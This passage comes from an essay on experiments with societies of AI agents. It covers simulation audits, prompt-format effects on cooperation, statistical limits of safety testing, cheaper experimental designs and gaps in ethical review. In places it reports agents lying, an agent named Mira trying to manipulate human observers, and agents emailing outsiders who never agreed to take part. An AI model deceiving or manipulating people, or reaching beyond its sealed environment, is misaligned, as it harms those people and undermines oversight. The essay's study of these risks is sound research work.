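Sheth and colleagues don't want to ban this research. They accept weaker guarantees for art and games, and object mainly to unconstrained systems in settings where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They think early safety work could prevent a hasty overreaction by regulators later. An experiment in a sealed world is compatible with their position and with Anthropic's, so the main disagreement is over experiments that can affect outsiders.

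### How much do these experiments teach?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations in which language-model agents imitate human social behaviour, drawn from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name stands for six conditions: agents should have varied profiles, interact, remember, receive minimal steering and be unaware of what the study is testing, and researchers should compare the results with real human data. The team found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one condition and that only 14 simulations met all six.

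To test awareness, the team showed six current models each simulation's instructions and asked what the study was about. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. Older models scored 50.8% in a pilot with 39 papers, so the problem may be growing as models improve, although the two sets of papers differ.

The same six models flagged 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards the result. This figure is less reliable, because one model flagged about 27% of the simulations and another flagged 72%. The models agreed only moderately with human judges.

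The team then reran five published experiments with the faults removed.

| Experiment | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | The share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
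| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Following the crowd | Agents discussed a question instead of seeing a tally of answers | Agents followed the crowd less, and in some settings not at all |
| Growth of a social network | Agents talked before choosing friends and saw no popularity counts | A few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest |

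Most of the effects in the five experiments weakened and one held up, although the paper's summary says that effects often "vanish or reverse". The telephone game comes closest to a reversal, because agents that had seemed faithful became unreliable. The team chose experiments that broke a condition, so these five can't show how often a typical result would fail.

In the friends-and-enemies experiment, it clearly mattered whether agents knew what was being tested. The experiment tests a theory from social psychology, which holds, for example, that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt made this purpose obvious, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning and acted on it. When it didn't, an agent with two friends who hated each other usually stayed friends with both, contrary to the theory.

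The audit concerns claims about people, and its conditions don't apply to research on machine groups for their own sake. A study of whether agents form cartels, for example, doesn't depend on whether people would do the same. Steering still matters, because if a prompt recommends intimidation, as Emergence World's did, intimidation by the agents is weak evidence of anything beyond the prompt's effect. The audit included ten open-ended societies, and the team could judge eight of them for steering. Five of those eight had prompts that steered the agents. In seven of eight societies, most of the models failed to guess the experiment's purpose. This offers limited reassurance, because an open-ended society has no single hypothesis to guess, and an agent can suspect that its world is a simulation without knowing what the experimenter wants.

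### Small changes with large effects

An experiment can meet all six conditions and still depend on a detail nobody thought was important. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers gave two agents the same strategic character, written either as a plain paragraph or as a descriptive list, and had them play ten rounds.

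GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. Across the three formats tested, the largest difference was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for a DeepSeek model.

For three of the four models, switching from a paragraph to a list changed cooperation more when agents played each other. A GPT-5.2 agent's cooperation changed by 27 points on average against simple programs with fixed strategies, and by 75 against another GPT-5.2 agent. For the DeepSeek model, interaction slightly reduced the effect. Testing one agent alone therefore can't show how much a detail will matter in a group.

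Such a change can also be hard to see from counts of posts and replies alone. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, Ye and colleagues rewrote the agents' character descriptions from bullet points into prose. GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7% of the time, but they directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. They engaged more with agents who held other opinions.

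Ye and colleagues propose a robustness audit, in which researchers would state their claim, decide in advance which design choices to vary, report how the result changes, and limit the claim to the conditions in which it held. Their earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), argues that a claim meant to guide policy needs far more checking than one meant to suggest a hypothesis, and that open-ended simulations are the hardest to audit.

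Such audits are rare for long experiments because they require so many runs. Testing every combination of ten design choices, each with two options, would take 1,024 runs. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11, but repeating each run 30 times to separate the effect from chance brings the total to 330. That many runs is feasible for a ten-round game but not for a town that runs for fifteen days.

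Even a robust simulation may be a poor guide to how people behave. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the direction of each effect in 30 classic experiments on human behaviour, then had agents act the experiments out. The best model scored 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. Asking a model what would happen may therefore work better than running a simulation, at least for famous experiments whose results could be in the training text.

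One example shows how a group can go wrong even when each member looks right. Two players try to choose the same number, 0 or 1. Each picks at random in the first round, and the first player repeats that choice in the second. The second player sees the first player's choice before the second round. Pairs of people always match in that round because the second player copies the choice, while pairs of models never match because the second player picks the other number. Yet every player chooses 1 half the time, so the individual records of people and models look identical.

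### Why weak evidence cuts both ways

Flaws in an experiment can produce reassuring results as well as alarming ones, so they don't justify ignoring only the alarming ones. A researcher who tried only the paragraph version of the Prisoner's Dilemma would have reported that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate almost perfectly. Removing an instruction made agents look better in the fake-news experiment and worse in the telephone game.

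A single run can show that a harm is possible, provided that the instructions didn't ask for it, but no number of peaceful runs can rule the harm out. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n peaceful runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, one peaceful run rules out only a harm that occurs in more than 95% of runs. Ten peaceful runs lower that limit to 26%, and 120 lower it to 2.5%. The limit applies only to the exact set-up tested, and reformatting the agents' characters could change how often the harm occurs.

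False alarms also reduce the value of an experiment. Suppose a company will gain $10 million if a group of agents works and lose $100 million if the group has a hidden flaw, and the chance of a flaw is 5%. Deploying without a test is worth $4.5 million on average. If an experiment would catch 60% of flaws and raise a false alarm about 10% of sound groups, and the company deploys only when there is no alarm, the average rises to $6.55 million. The experiment is then worth running if its cost, including the risk it creates, is below about $2 million. But if it raised false alarms about more than 32% of sound groups, the company would do better to ignore the results, and the experiment would not be worth any risk.

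### What cheaper experiments can answer

Much of what people want to know about AI societies doesn't require running one for weeks.

| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many short runs | How often a behaviour occurs and what triggers it | Habits that take days to develop |
| Weaker models or smaller groups | Whether the software, monitors and stop controls work | How stronger models or larger groups behave |
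| A harmful habit planted in a sealed world | Whether it spreads, and which safeguards stop it | Whether it would arise without help |
| One long, open-ended run | Problems that nobody thought to look for | How common they are and what caused them |

Many short runs can take less agent time than one long run. Anthropic's turf war experiment used three agents for four hours and ran 120 times per model, for a total of 60 agent-days per model. A single fifteen-day town with ten agents takes 150. The short runs gave a usable estimate of how often each model reached a truce, while the town showed only one course of events. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the early days of a run could become a standard test on their own, but a one-week test would have missed the lies told in the Claude town.

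An experimenter can get some of the benefits of both one long run and many short ones by running one society for a long time, saving it, and starting short runs from the saved state. Thirty one-day runs from day 10 would take 40 days of simulation, compared with 330 if each began from scratch. All thirty would share the same first ten days, though, so the experimenter couldn't tell from them whether that history was typical.

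Weaker models are safer if they escape, but experiments on them can overstate or understate the risks of stronger models. Older Claude models looked worse than their successors in the turf war, but in the sepsis task the largest gap between a team and a single agent appeared in one of the most capable models. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, which wouldn't know about later experiments. That could help research on people, but it wouldn't show how current agents behave.

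Researchers can identify causes most clearly when they plant the problem themselves. Because Anthropic controlled the lying scout in its experiment, it could compare each model with two simple rules, one of trusting everyone and one of ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Nobody could make that comparison in a town where researchers don't control which agents lie and often don't know the truth.

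I think a long, open-ended run is worth its risk when the question is about slow change, shorter experiments have already tested the obvious causes, and a surprising result would change what someone does next. The run should also be sealed off from the outside world. Entertainment is a poor reason to expose strangers to the risks of a run that fails these tests.

### Who decides?

University ethics boards usually review research on human participants, and an AI society has none. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors whether a board approved their work. Its guidance, reproduced in *AgentForesight* (2026), lets them answer "N/A" if the research involves no human subjects. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), a paper on groups of agents, answers "N/A". So does *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026), whose experiments were all simulated.

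That answer follows the rule and is reasonable for a closed simulation. But the question covers only people who take part, and an AI society can affect people who don't. The programmers who received AI Village's emails had not joined a study. In Emergence World, Mira tried to manipulate the people watching, and the main text of Akkil and colleagues' paper mentions no ethics review or outside approval.

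No one is required to review these experiments for the agents' welfare either. The blog post by Akkil and colleagues describes Mira's vote for its own removal but doesn't discuss Mira's welfare.

OpenAI's stop rules and outside assessments apply to its own models and training, and they don't bind a university that runs a society on a model with public weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. It requires them to report critical safety incidents, and the biggest must also publish safety frameworks. It doesn't require anyone to approve an experiment in advance, and it doesn't cover a start-up that rents a model from one of those companies.

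Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk from groups of agents, but their report covers organisations that deploy agents rather than people who run experiments on them. In an AI society run by one organisation, the team that wants the results usually holds all the controls.

None of these arrangements requires independent approval before an AI society starts running. Sheth and colleagues want governments to mandate audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they don't say how capable that is. They also want funders to press researchers to address safety, which could happen sooner because it needs no new law.

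Conferences could make a smaller change by asking authors whether their agents could affect anyone who hadn't agreed to take part. Researchers with sealed simulations could answer in a sentence, and the others would have to explain their safeguards. However, researchers would answer only after running the experiment, and a company that publishes its results in a blog post would never have to answer at all.
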